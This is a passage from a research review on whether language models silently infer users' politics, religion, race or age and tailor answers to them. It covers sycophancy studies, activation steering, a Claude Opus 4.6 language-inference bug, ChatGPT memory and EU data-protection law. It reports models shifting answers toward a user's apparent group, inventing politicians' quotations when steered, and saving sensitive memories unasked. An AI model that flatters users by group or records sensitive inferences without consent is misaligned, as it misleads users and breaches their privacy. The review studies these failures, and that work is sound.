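Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effect of users' opinions from that of their political group. They gave 13 models 450 short news items about policy and asked for commentary. Some prompts included a profile of a political group, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", as the user's background. Others included a personal argument for one side with no hint of identity, and others included both or neither. Other language models then scored each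 comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

A group profile alone moved all 13 models towards that group's politics. For each model, Fu and colleagues calculated the gap between its shift for right-leaning users and its shift for left-leaning ones. Kimi-K2.5 had a gap of 15.8 points for group profiles but moved slightly away from stated opinions (a gap of −5.2). Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 4.6 for profiles and 10.3 for opinions. Models with larger gaps for profiles tended to have smaller gaps for opinions (rank correlation −0.76), so a test of sycophancy that used only stated opinions would miss some of the models that react most to identity.

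When a user's profile conflicted with the opinion they had expressed, models sometimes followed the profile. Kimi-K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right for a "Committed Conservative" who had argued for the left. This suggests that a model may assume what someone thinks from their group. Silent inference also involves working out the group from ordinary writing, which the model didn't have to do here because the prompt stated the group. The prompt also told the model that it was writing for a user with that background, which may have encouraged it to tailor its commentary.

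Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether a user's stated opinions affect answers to questions about other subjects. They gave GPT-4o a user's views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, through either its memory or custom instructions, a setting where users describe themselves. They then asked eight such questions and compared the answers for a Republican-leaning user, a Democratic-leaning user and one who had revealed nothing.

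When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested border security to the Republican-leaning user with custom instructions and clean energy to the Democratic-leaning one. Answers for Republican-leaning users used the words "economy" and "local" more often, and those for Democratic-leaning users used "global" and "democracy" more often. But answers about the effects of climate change were nearly the same for everyone, and the choice of news stories showed no political pattern.

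The study is small, with only one answer per user and method for most questions, so some differences may be random. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured how similar two answers were by dividing the number of distinct words they shared by the number that appeared in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The answers for the two Republican-leaning users, one set up through memory and the other through custom instructions, had an average similarity of 0.23. When both users were set up through memory, the similarity between answers for the Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning users was 0.24. By this measure, changing the user's politics made no more difference than changing how ChatGPT received the same views. The measure is crude because it ignores what the words mean, but it gives little support to the pattern the researchers saw when they read the answers.

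### When models have only chat histories

In the closest test of silent inference about beliefs, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 American college students to use a chatbot for two weeks as they normally would. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, mostly about practical matters. The researchers then generated answers to new questions with and without each student's chat history.

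First, they tested for sycophancy with ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts whose posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user was at fault. Without any history, the share of sycophantic answers ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding a summary of the user, similar to a chatbot's memory, raised it by 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full histories raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

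Much of the effect of the full histories may have nothing to do with the user. Unrelated chats of the same length, written by a language model, raised the rate by 9 points for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The user's gender and politics made no significant difference. The summaries had a larger effect, possibly because they came with an instruction to personalize.

Jain and colleagues then tested whether seeing a student's history brought a model's political answers closer to that student's views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each described a policy the US government could adopt on subjects such as abortion, immigration and taxes. Students rated how well each answer matched their politics on a four-point scale, without knowing which answer had used their history. On average, the history made no significant difference to the ratings for either model.

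The researchers also had each model guess the students' politics from their history, and the students rated the guesses for accuracy. Answers written with the history matched students' views better when the students had rated the guess as accurate. Students rated the match about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini when they had called the guess "very accurate" than when the model had declined to guess.

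Silent inferences about politics could explain this result, but so could differences between the students. The regression, as Jain and colleagues describe it, does not account for the possibility that students who rated the guesses as accurate would also have given higher ratings to answers written without their history. Some students may rate everything generously, or hold views close to those a model assumes by default. If the effect is real, an audit that averaged over all users could miss it, because it would be concentrated among people whose politics the model had guessed correctly.

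## Whether an inferred identity or the topic causes the change

Comparing the answers different groups get can't show whether a model inferred who was writing or only reacted to the topic. Some researchers have therefore measured topics as well as groups, and others have altered models' activations to see what changes.

### The same questions, with topics measured

Neplenbroek and colleagues took 50 questions from each of the five subjects in Kearney and colleagues' question set and placed them after English conversations from two collections. One was PRISM again, and the other was the Community Alignment Dataset, which has 26,521 conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answered the questions.

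Where salary suggestions differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. The largest gap in yes-or-no answers was 4.9 percentage points, on questions about benefits. Suggested salaries could differ by as much as $20,000 between two individual conversations.

That contrast exaggerates how little groups matter, because averages over many people always vary less than individuals do. A fairer comparison takes pairs of people and asks how far apart their answers are. For Gemma's salary suggestions on PRISM, the average differences were:

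| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Topic clearly matters more than group. A different topic adds $173 to $184 to the difference between two people's suggestions, and a different group adds $3 to $14. But two people who share both a topic and a group still get suggestions $1,494 apart, which is 89% of the difference between two people who share neither. Most of the variation therefore comes from something else in the conversations. Some of it may still be subject matter, since PRISM has only 22 topic clusters and they leave out 30% of conversations. The table also averages over every attribute, which could hide a larger effect from one of them, such as religion.

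Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded only the answer the model gave, whereas Kearney and colleagues recorded the probability of each yes or no. Recording only the answer is closer to what a user sees, but it misses any shift in probability too small to turn a "No" into a "Yes".

### How much of the group gap topics explain

Neplenbroek and colleagues then used regressions to find out which features of a conversation best predicted the advice that followed. The candidates included topic, the user's group, emotion, politeness, readability and counts of words by category. With so many features, an ordinary regression would fit noise, so they chose the coefficients β that minimise

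Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ₁Σ|β| + λ₂Σβ²

where y is the model's advice and ŷ the regression's prediction. The last two terms penalise large coefficients and push unhelpful ones towards zero.

Topic was generally the strongest predictor. For Llama's salary suggestions on the Community Alignment data, the regression explained 77.5% of the variance. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher suggestions, while conversations about budgets or job hunting led to lower ones. Other effects are harder to explain. People who had discussed pets were more likely to be advised to see a doctor. Requests for creative writing made Qwen's legal answers more favourable to the user, but some made Gemma's less favourable. The pattern was weaker on PRISM, where topic had no weight in predicting Qwen's political answers.

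Organisers gave participants the opening prompt in about three quarters of the Community Alignment conversations, and Neplenbroek and colleagues describe these prompts as randomly assigned. This makes a regression on the data more informative than usual. If participants are randomly assigned to write about luxury travel, the higher salaries that follow can't be due to the kind of person who likes to discuss it.

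If gaps between groups come from people's choice of topic, random assignment should also shrink them. For attributes recorded in both collections, 48% of comparisons showed a significant group difference on PRISM, where people chose their own topics, and 28% did on the Community Alignment data, which used random assignment. The drop fits the topic explanation, although the participants also differed between the two collections. Something other than topic choice must explain the differences that remained under random assignment.

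People's choices on PRISM did differ by group. Younger users talked more about job hunting, and they got slightly lower salary suggestions. Women and non-binary users talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, a topic that preceded more liberal answers. (In Kearney and colleagues' study of other models, it was older users who got the lower salaries, so neither explanation produces the same gap in every model.)

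The evidence that topics explain the differences between groups is much weaker than the evidence that topics change answers. Adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of group membership by only 14% on average. In the study's breakdown, the reduction was about 7% on PRISM and about 20% on the Community Alignment data. It should have been larger on PRISM, because a topic can stand in for a group only if the groups choose different topics. PRISM's broad clusters may measure topic too crudely to account for much of the group effect. On the Community Alignment data, adding hundreds of topics may have changed how strongly the regression penalty shrank every other coefficient.

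### Wrong guesses can still change answers

The other argument for the text view is that models are bad at guessing who is writing. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model than the three that gave advice, to guess seven attributes from each PRISM conversation. It did better than always choosing the largest group on only two of them, gender (58.6% against 49.8%) and English proficiency (70.4% against 58.9%). On religion it did slightly worse (58.8% against 59.9%). It never guessed that anyone was over 55.

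The researchers had switched off Kimi's step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered its scores. They used probes on only the two smaller models. The probes scored at best around 0.7, where chance is 0.5, at distinguishing two equally large groups, such as people under 25 and people over 54. So these models' activations hold some information about users, but not much.

Poor accuracy limits the gap that inference can create between real groups, but not the effect of inference on an individual. Suppose a model suggests $2,000 less to anyone it classifies as a woman, and it classifies 60% of women and 50% of men that way. The average gap between women and men is then 10% of $2,000, or $200. An auditor would consider that gap too small to worry about, although the model suggested $2,000 less to more than half the users because of a guess about their gender.

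*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* offers some evidence that an inferred identity affects a model's answers. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 questions on health, pay and law, with cues to whether the user was Black or white. They then asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The model's guess predicted its answers better than the race the cue was meant to convey. GPT-5.2's salary suggestions differed by $1,239 according to the guessed race and by $238 according to the intended race. Its answers on health and law barely differed according to the guessed race.

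The effect of the model's guess may largely be the effect of the prompt stating that the user was Black, which is a simpler explanation of this result than the profiling view. GPT-5.2 and Llama guessed "Black" over 99% of the time when the prompt stated that the user was Black, and less than 2% of the time when the only cue was a Black user's earlier conversation. If the regressions pooled all the cues, as the description suggests, then the prompts on which a model guessed "Black" were mostly those that stated it.

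A cue can also change a model's answers without any guess about identity that researchers can detect. OLMo never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. Readability, measured by sentence length and word complexity, predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and subject. OLMo might still have represented the user's race without naming it when asked.

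### Stated and implied identity

The text view also draws on evidence that stated and implied identities affect answers differently. In the race study, the kind of cue mattered more than the race it conveyed. Black and white cues of the same kind shifted answers almost identically (a correlation of 0.98), while different kinds of cue for the same group shifted them less similarly (0.66).

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* supports the same conclusion for age, gender and ethnicity. Across seven models, stating the attribute in the user's message produced significant group differences in 20 of 24 combinations of task and attribute. Real conversation histories produced significant differences in 9 combinations, and another cue produced the same pattern of differences in only two of those nine. The researchers conclude that models don't seem to connect a user's history with their internal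 representation of a stated identity.

The patterns might also not match for other reasons. A person who volunteers their age before asking a question seems to want the model to take it into account, while an earlier chat gives no such hint. The study also used only five conversations to represent each group and did not control their content, so an apparent gender difference between five chats by women and five by men could easily be a difference in topics. The mismatch is evidence against a single representation of identity that every cue feeds into, but it doesn't rule out several weaker ones.

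### Following a cue through the model

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied what happens between the cue and the answer. They had GPT-4o write 50 sets of matched conversations. Within a set, each exchange kept the same topic across versions. In one version, every user message contained a cue to a race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa. In another, every user message contained neutral filler instead. Neither version named the attribute, and both ended with a request for five films.

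Yan and colleagues measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed between the two versions, and how many of the films GPT-4o associated with the group. Cues that the user was Black, or was a child, changed the recommendations of all five models they tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, but cues that the user was white did not change any model's recommendations.

They then subtracted the activations. With A standing for the activation at the end of the film request,

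ΔA = A(with cues) − A(neutral)

They divided the length of ΔA by the length of the activation for the request alone to compare layers. They used only layers where copying activations from one version into the other changed the output. The larger this difference was for a pair of conversations, the more the recommendations tended to change. The correlation was 0.87 for cues to an Asian user in Llama 3 8B, and ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across models for cues to a Black user when they measured the change in plots. The correlation was usually weak where a cue barely changed the recommendations.

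These correlations show that the activations and the output change together, but they aren't specific to identity, because ΔA measures any difference between the conversations. Mentioning chess in every message would presumably also change both the activations and the films.

The experiments with two kinds of cue are more revealing. Yan and colleagues wrote conversations with, for example, two cues to race and two to gender, and tried to rebuild the resulting ΔA from the differences that each kind of cue produced alone:

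ΔA(both) ≈ α ΔA(race) + β ΔA(gender)

This scored 0.65 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, compared with 0.44 from a single kind of cue. The changes in the recommendations did not add up in the same way. With both kinds of cue, the recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes from each kind alone. The two influences may simply compete for places in a list of only five films, as two topics would.

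When the researchers tried to rebuild ΔA using a different conversation with cues to the same groups, the score fell to about 0.10. If every cue to a Black user put the model into much the same "Black user" state, the different conversation should have worked nearly as well. Most of the change in activations was apparently specific to the content of the original conversation, which is easier to explain on the text view.

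All the conversations about a group still had something in common that affected the output. Yan and colleagues averaged the differences for each attribute to get a direction, then subtracted the part of the activation along it. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting the race direction at the highest strength reduced the share of films associated with the cued race by 13 percentage points when the conversation also contained cues to age. Subtracting a random direction had almost no effect. In Mistral 7B, subtracting the gender direction reduced the share of gender-associated films by 17 points and left the share of race-associated films unchanged. The targeted films became significantly less common in seven of 18 settings, and the other attribute's films stayed the same in only three of those seven.

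The operation deletes the component along the direction at strength 1. At strength 5, the highest, it subtracts five times the component, which reverses its direction and makes it four times its original size. Part of the 13-point drop may therefore come from pushing the model away from certain films rather than from removing an inference.

Yan and colleagues trace a chain from cue to activation to behaviour, but they say it doesn't show that the model infers an identity beforehand. A mention of Kwanzaa is a clue to the user's race, but it is also a topic, and a film about Black families would be a reasonable suggestion for anyone who brought it up. Their design can't separate the effect of an inferred identity from the effect of the topic, because each direction is an average over cues with related content.

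*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) provides further evidence that stereotypes can depend on wording. Shan and Mueller asked Gemma-2-9B to assign a race or gender to names and to professions, and used a tool that splits activations into thousands of features to find those that influenced its choices. Many of the features responded to formal or technical language rather than to any mention of a group. Switching off the features that contributed most to labelling names by race reduced racial stereotyping of professions by 34%, while accuracy on the names fell by only 2%. For gender, stereotyping fell by 6% and accuracy rose slightly. So a model can lose some of its stereotypes about a group and still recognise the group. However, other ways of selecting features nearly doubled the racial bias or reduced accuracy on names by 14.5%, so recognition and stereotyping are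 not fully separate. The task also told the model to choose a race for each profession, which is very different from advising a user who has never mentioned their race.

### A direction for partisanship

Tam studied political leaning in 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. When asked, Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified the party of a tweet's author 64.4% of the time. A probe on the activations at its 18th layer scored 0.945 at telling the parties apart. Tam takes the gap as a sign that the model holds much more partisan information than its answers show.

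The probe's score is the pair-sorting measure from the Facebook research, while the model's is the share of tweets it labels correctly. The probe's average readings for the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If each party's readings followed a bell curve of the same width, a cut-off halfway between the averages would label about 83% of tweets correctly. That is still well above the model's 64.4%, but the probe was trained on labelled tweets and the model was not. The probe could also have learned to recognise individual politicians, unless Tam kept each politician's tweets together when dividing the data for testing.

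The direction seems to consist partly of topics. Tam broke it down into features, and five of the ten most influential ones responded to recognisable political content. One responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another responded to voting rights, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic.

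Tam then steered the model along this direction while it completed 150 prompts. Given "Medicare for All would", it described fairer and more effective care when steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. It sometimes invented quotations from real politicians whose views matched the direction. Steering even changed which cities it suggested moving to (Austin and Portland when steered left, Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right), but hardly changed its advice on cars and home energy. Removing the direction did not reliably make the model neutral. It still gave a conservative answer to the Medicare prompt, "a step back for patient care".

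Steering shows that a direction *can* drive the output. Concluding that it normally does so in response to users requires three more facts. First, the writing of real Republicans and Democrats must move the activation along this direction while the model answers an ordinary question. Second, the movement must be large enough to affect the answer. Tam's pushes were 15% to 30% of the activation's length, so if a typical user's messages moved it by 1%, the experiment would reveal little about their effect. Third, the direction must represent the *user's* politics. It came from the style and content of partisan tweets, and Tam's prompts were unfinished sentences and short questions that gave no hint of the user's politics. Pushing along it may therefore have made the model write as a Republican rather than treat the user as one. The experiment doesn't establish Tam's conclusion that the model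 returns answers matching the partisanship it infers in a user.

### English questions answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 from its training sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language, and the topic of the messages is a poor explanation for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English descriptions. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was really a language other than English.

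One message that drew a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Russian also appeared in the descriptions before the model reached the word "vodka". In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer well before the model began to write it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

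These references persisted, so the researchers suspected faulty training data, and they found it. Someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. The best way to predict those responses was to infer the prompt's original language from slight traces in the English. Training had therefore rewarded the model for guessing a writer's background and acting on the guess.

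This is the most convincing case in which a model appears to use an inference about its user that nobody asked for, but it also has gaps. The descriptions can contain false claims, and "the user is a native Russian speaker" is hard to check. The early references to Russian might reflect only a plan to answer in Russian, not a belief about the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not report altering the representation of the user's language to see whether the answer returned to English. The case also comes from a training error that directly rewarded the inference. Ordinary training data may reward guesses about religion or politics much less.

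### An experiment that could separate the causes

Existing studies each supply part of a better test. Researchers can first measure how much an identity could matter by stating it outright. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) did this with Mistral 7B, using it to predict how groups such as Asian Hindus answered American opinion surveys. Some parts of the model arranged the groups much as their real opinions did, but replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their average error. If a stated identity has so little effect on a task, a weakly inferred one probably has even less, although training a model to ignore stated identities could reverse this.

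The main experiment needs people whose attributes are known, chatting about topics that the researchers assign at random. After each chat, the model answers the same unrelated question, for example about a starting salary. Write Y(x, b) for its answer when the chat is x and its representation of the user's attribute is b, and b(x) for the representation that chat x normally produces. For two chats x₀ and x₁,

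effect through identity = Y(x₀, b(x₁)) − Y(x₀, b(x₀))

effect through everything else = Y(x₁, b(x₀)) − Y(x₀, b(x₀))

Researchers measure the effect through identity by keeping the first chat and copying in only the representation of the user from the second. The copied value comes from a real chat, so the change has a natural size, unlike Tam's pushes. They measure the effect that does not go through identity by changing the chat while holding the representation of the user fixed.

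The representation must be about the user and not the subject, which researchers can check with pairs such as "I'm fasting this month" and "my neighbour is fasting this month". The two explanations then make different predictions:

| Change | If inferred identity is the cause | If topic is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, new topic | Answer changes only if the estimate of the user does | Answer changes |
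| Same topic, cue describes the user instead of a neighbour | Answer changes | Answer stays about the same |
| Same chat, representation of the user copied from another | Answer changes | Answer stays about the same |
| New chat, representation of the user held fixed | Most of the difference disappears | Most of the difference remains |

Copying also makes the experiment practical. Gemma's salary suggestions for two people with the same topic and group differed by about $1,500, which implies a standard deviation of roughly $1,300 if they follow a bell curve. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $100 effect by comparing separate groups of people, researchers would need about 2,800 people in each group, more than PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset have combined. Comparing two answers to the same chat removes most of that variation because the rest of the conversation stays constant.

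## Which inferences people and the law accept

Few people would want a model to ignore everything it could infer about them. Developers therefore need to know which inferences a model should avoid making, using or storing. EU data protection law addresses this in fair detail for religion and politics, though it predates chatbots.

### Religion and politics under the GDPR

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing personal data "revealing" someone's political opinions or religious beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The prohibition also covers data about ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not age or gender. Processing means almost anything an organisation does with data, including storing and analysing it.

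A reader could work out someone's religion from a message about fasting. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on such indirect clues in 2022 (case C-184/20). A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. Because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from that name, the court ruled that publishing it counted as processing sensitive data.

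This was not obvious from the wording of Article 9, which covers data "revealing" religious or political beliefs but data "concerning" sexual orientation. "Concerning" suggests a more direct link. The court read both words broadly, because a narrow reading would weaken the protection. Its formal ruling mentions only sexual orientation, although the Lithuanian court had also asked about political opinions. If anything, the broad reading is easier to justify for beliefs, since Article 9 already uses the broader word, "revealing", for them.

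In a later case about Meta, C-252/21, the CJEU applied Article 9 where a social network's processing "allows" sensitive information to be revealed, whether or not the company set out to learn it. According to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*, an Austrian court also treated statistical estimates of people's "party affinities" as sensitive data.

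Read literally, the rule is too broad. If liking Britney Spears's page helps to predict sexual orientation, someone could infer something sensitive from almost any long chat history, and a chatbot's operator would need explicit consent or another exception to process it. The court didn't specify in its 2022 judgment how reliable an inference must be for the rule to apply. It also didn't have to decide whether a model "reveals" a person's religion by encoding it in activations that nobody reads.

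### Changes that are not yet law

A draft EU proposal that leaked in November 2025 would have made the rule much narrower, protecting only data that "directly revealed" a sensitive trait (IAPP, *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*). A recipe request that mentioned fasting would probably not have been protected. The European Commission left this change out of the Digital Omnibus, the proposal it published that month. Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved" by the omission (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

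The proposal includes an exception for "incidental and residual" processing of sensitive data when companies develop or operate AI. The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, welcomed the exception's aim in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) but asked for a clearer scope and for safeguards throughout a system's life. The exception might cover a chatbot that encodes a user's religion while answering a recipe question, but it would be harder to apply to a profile the service builds on purpose.

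The member states agreed on their own position on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, it would allow companies to train AI on sensitive data under new safeguards. Negotiations on the final text can start only once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. Until the EU adopts a change, Article 9 and the court's broad reading of it still apply.

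### Why the AI Act doesn't cover ordinary text

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, bans systems that use people's biometric data to infer their political opinions, religious beliefs or certain other traits. It defines biometric data as the product of technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of their face. The content of a message doesn't fit that definition, so the ban stops a company from inferring people's religion from their faces but not from their recipe requests. The GDPR still applies to both kinds of inference.

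The European Parliament approved amendments to the AI Act in June 2026. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), describes them as keeping the law's main provisions.

California's law depends more on a company's purpose. The California Consumer Privacy Act treats inferences a company draws to profile someone as personal information. It also lets people limit some uses of sensitive data, including data about religious beliefs, but only if the company processes the data to infer characteristics about them.

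### How memory turns an inference into a record

A model computes its activations from scratch in each conversation, so an inference about the user normally disappears when the chat ends. But a chatbot's memory feature can preserve the inference by saving a sentence about the user and supplying it to the model in later chats, where the model treats it as a stated fact. A wrong guess can then affect conversations that don't contain the original cue.

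*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ChatGPT. Eighty users donated chat histories they had obtained under the GDPR's right of access, and 65 of the histories contained a total of 2,050 memory entries. Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message with wording such as "remember" or "store", so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The search could have missed requests worded differently, but it would have had to miss a great many for users to have requested most of the entries.

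GPT-4o then labelled 28% of the entries as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing Article 9 data, most often about health. It labelled 52% as containing psychological detail, mostly about what users wanted. Beliefs appeared in 11% of the psychological entries, but this category included any view of reality or of oneself, so the figure is weak evidence of how often entries covered religion or politics. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on the two legal categories, so the 28% and 7% figures are rough.

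According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation says the company trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as religion or health, unless the user asks. Yet about 144 of the 2,050 saved entries (7%) were sensitive, and users had requested only 84 entries in total. Even if all 84 were sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive entries without a request. Labelling errors could account for some of these.

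Dash and colleagues also conclude that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. But they measured this as the share of a memory's words that appear in a comparison text. For the 84% figure, that text was the user's full history, including earlier memories, where common words would match by chance. When they compared each memory with only the message that triggered it, the figure was 47%.

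In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o classified 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased from the user's history, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access. When one user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That inference is reasonable, but so is inferring that a user who asks for fasting recipes is Muslim.

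These figures describe an older system. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced one that combines past conversations into a continually updated profile, according to Yildirim's *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* (2026). Users can read a summary of the profile, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit things the system uses. This is a problem for the dashboard view, because users can't correct assumptions that the summary leaves out.

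ChatGPT has carried advertising since February 2026. OpenAI says it can use past chats and memories to choose ads for users who have turned on personalized advertising. It also says that advertisers can't see those chats or memories and that ads don't influence answers. These commitments cover what data OpenAI stores and how it uses or shares that data, but they don't limit what the model infers during a conversation.

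### Whether people can foresee what they reveal

To avoid these inferences, users would first have to recognise which details give them away. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested this with 240 Americans. Each person read four short texts from SynthPAI, the collection of comments by invented people, and rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes. Only one attribute was inferable from each text.

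On average, people identified that attribute 48% of the time. Random answers would have scored 40%, because two of the five points on the rating scale counted as a yes. Participants did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). The researchers found no link between scores and how often people used chatbots.

After learning what a model could infer, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four texts they saw, and 28% weren't concerned about any. Their concern hardly varied between attributes, whereas European law protects some much more than others. But the eight attributes didn't include religion or politics, so the survey can't show whether people consider these more sensitive.

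Participants then tried to rewrite the texts to hide the attribute without changing the meaning. They succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12% when it made them more general. The Rescriber figures include only texts where it found something to change.

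Many failed rewrites changed the wording but kept the clue. One writer said that people respected "me driving them around" more after they turned 30, from which a model could infer that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed the phrase to giving people rides, which didn't prevent the inference. ChatGPT prevented it by removing any mention of driving.

In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common strategy but worked only 37% of the time. Replacing a detail with something more general worked 67% of the time, and deleting it worked 63% of the time. The researchers tried to select equal numbers of successes and failures, so these rates overstate success across all the rewrites, and the ranking of strategies is more informative.

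People may be better at spotting clues in their own messages than in comments by invented strangers. Still, the results make it hard to argue that users accept an inference simply by sending the text it came from. Someone who asks for a recipe may not realise that the request also suggests their religion.

### Three cases

The four views lead to different rules for a child's question, a recipe and a question about political facts. The text view is a claim about causes and includes no moral rule, so its column is based on the assumption that its supporters object when irrelevant text changes an answer.

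| Case | Profiling view | Text view | Dashboard view | Rights view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simpler answer for a child** | Acceptable if the facts stay the same | Acceptable if the model is matching the message's language | Acceptable if the user can see and correct the estimated age | Acceptable, since age isn't a belief, unless the estimate decides something important |
| **Recipe without pork for someone who seems Muslim** | Acceptable, since a recipe isn't a fact that must be the same for everyone | Acceptable if the request calls for it, but not because of an unrelated earlier chat | Acceptable if the model shows its assumption | Not acceptable in the strong form if the user hasn't disclosed a religion |
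| **Different political facts for left and right** | Not acceptable | Not acceptable, whichever cue caused it | Users may choose the emphasis, but letting them choose the facts would harm others | Not acceptable, and inferring the politics is already a wrong |

The child's question is the easiest case. A model can often match the simplicity of the message without estimating the writer's age. If it does estimate one, the likely mistake is to give a childish explanation to an adult writing in a second language, who can then ask for more detail. A reasonable standard would let estimated age change the vocabulary and length of an answer but not its facts. The standard should be stricter if the estimate blocks an adult from part of a service. GPT-3.5's 66% accuracy at telling whether dating-site users were over 30 would be far too low for that purpose.

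The recipe depends on diet, and religion is an unreliable guide to diet. Suppose someone who once asked about prayer times now wants a dinner menu, and the model silently leaves out pork and wine. The user may not follow those rules, or may be cooking for people who don't. The model could instead ask whether anyone has dietary restrictions. An answer of "halal" would also reveal a religion indirectly under the court's broad reading, but the user would have chosen to give it. If the request mentions a fast, the model can plan around the stated hours. The standard here would be to use the need the user expressed and keep the inferred religion out of memory. An auditor with access to the full memory could check it for an inferred religion much more easily than they could check the model's activations.

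A user's politics has no bearing on the correct answer to a factual question about politics, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president, so relying on an inference about it would fail the relevance test in Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences. A dashboard wouldn't solve the problem, because a display reading "Republican, 70%" doesn't show users which factual answers the model has changed for them. The standard would be that everyone gets the same factual answer, whatever their earlier messages suggest about their politics. A model could meet this standard while still encoding the user's politics, which would satisfy the profiling view but not the strong form of the rights view.

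Even this standard needs to allow small differences, because many kinds of earlier chats shift a model's answers slightly. If a user's apparent politics raised the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 52.5%, the model would fail a rule that allowed no difference but could pass one that allowed a changed answer for one user in 40.

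## Whether training and instructions can stop a model using what it infers

A developer who wants everyone to get the same factual answer, whatever their earlier messages suggest about them, can change a model's instructions, the text it reads or its weights. Most tests of these methods use a stated identity or opinion as the cue. A stated cue is easier to find and remove than an inferred one, so the tests probably overstate how well the methods would work when a model infers someone's religion from a recipe request.

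### Telling the model to ignore who is asking

To follow an instruction to ignore someone's race or religion, a model has to work out what it would have answered without knowing it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B made 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, once with the person's race and gender included and once with both removed. The table shows the average distance between the two answers, in log odds.

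| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. For Qwen, a distance of 1.34 is enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%, and 2.49 would turn it into 92%. Yet the instructions partly reduced the average gaps between groups, so an audit that only compared groups would have shown an improvement. Both results are possible because the instructions also changed the answers for everyone, for example by making Qwen more likely to say yes.

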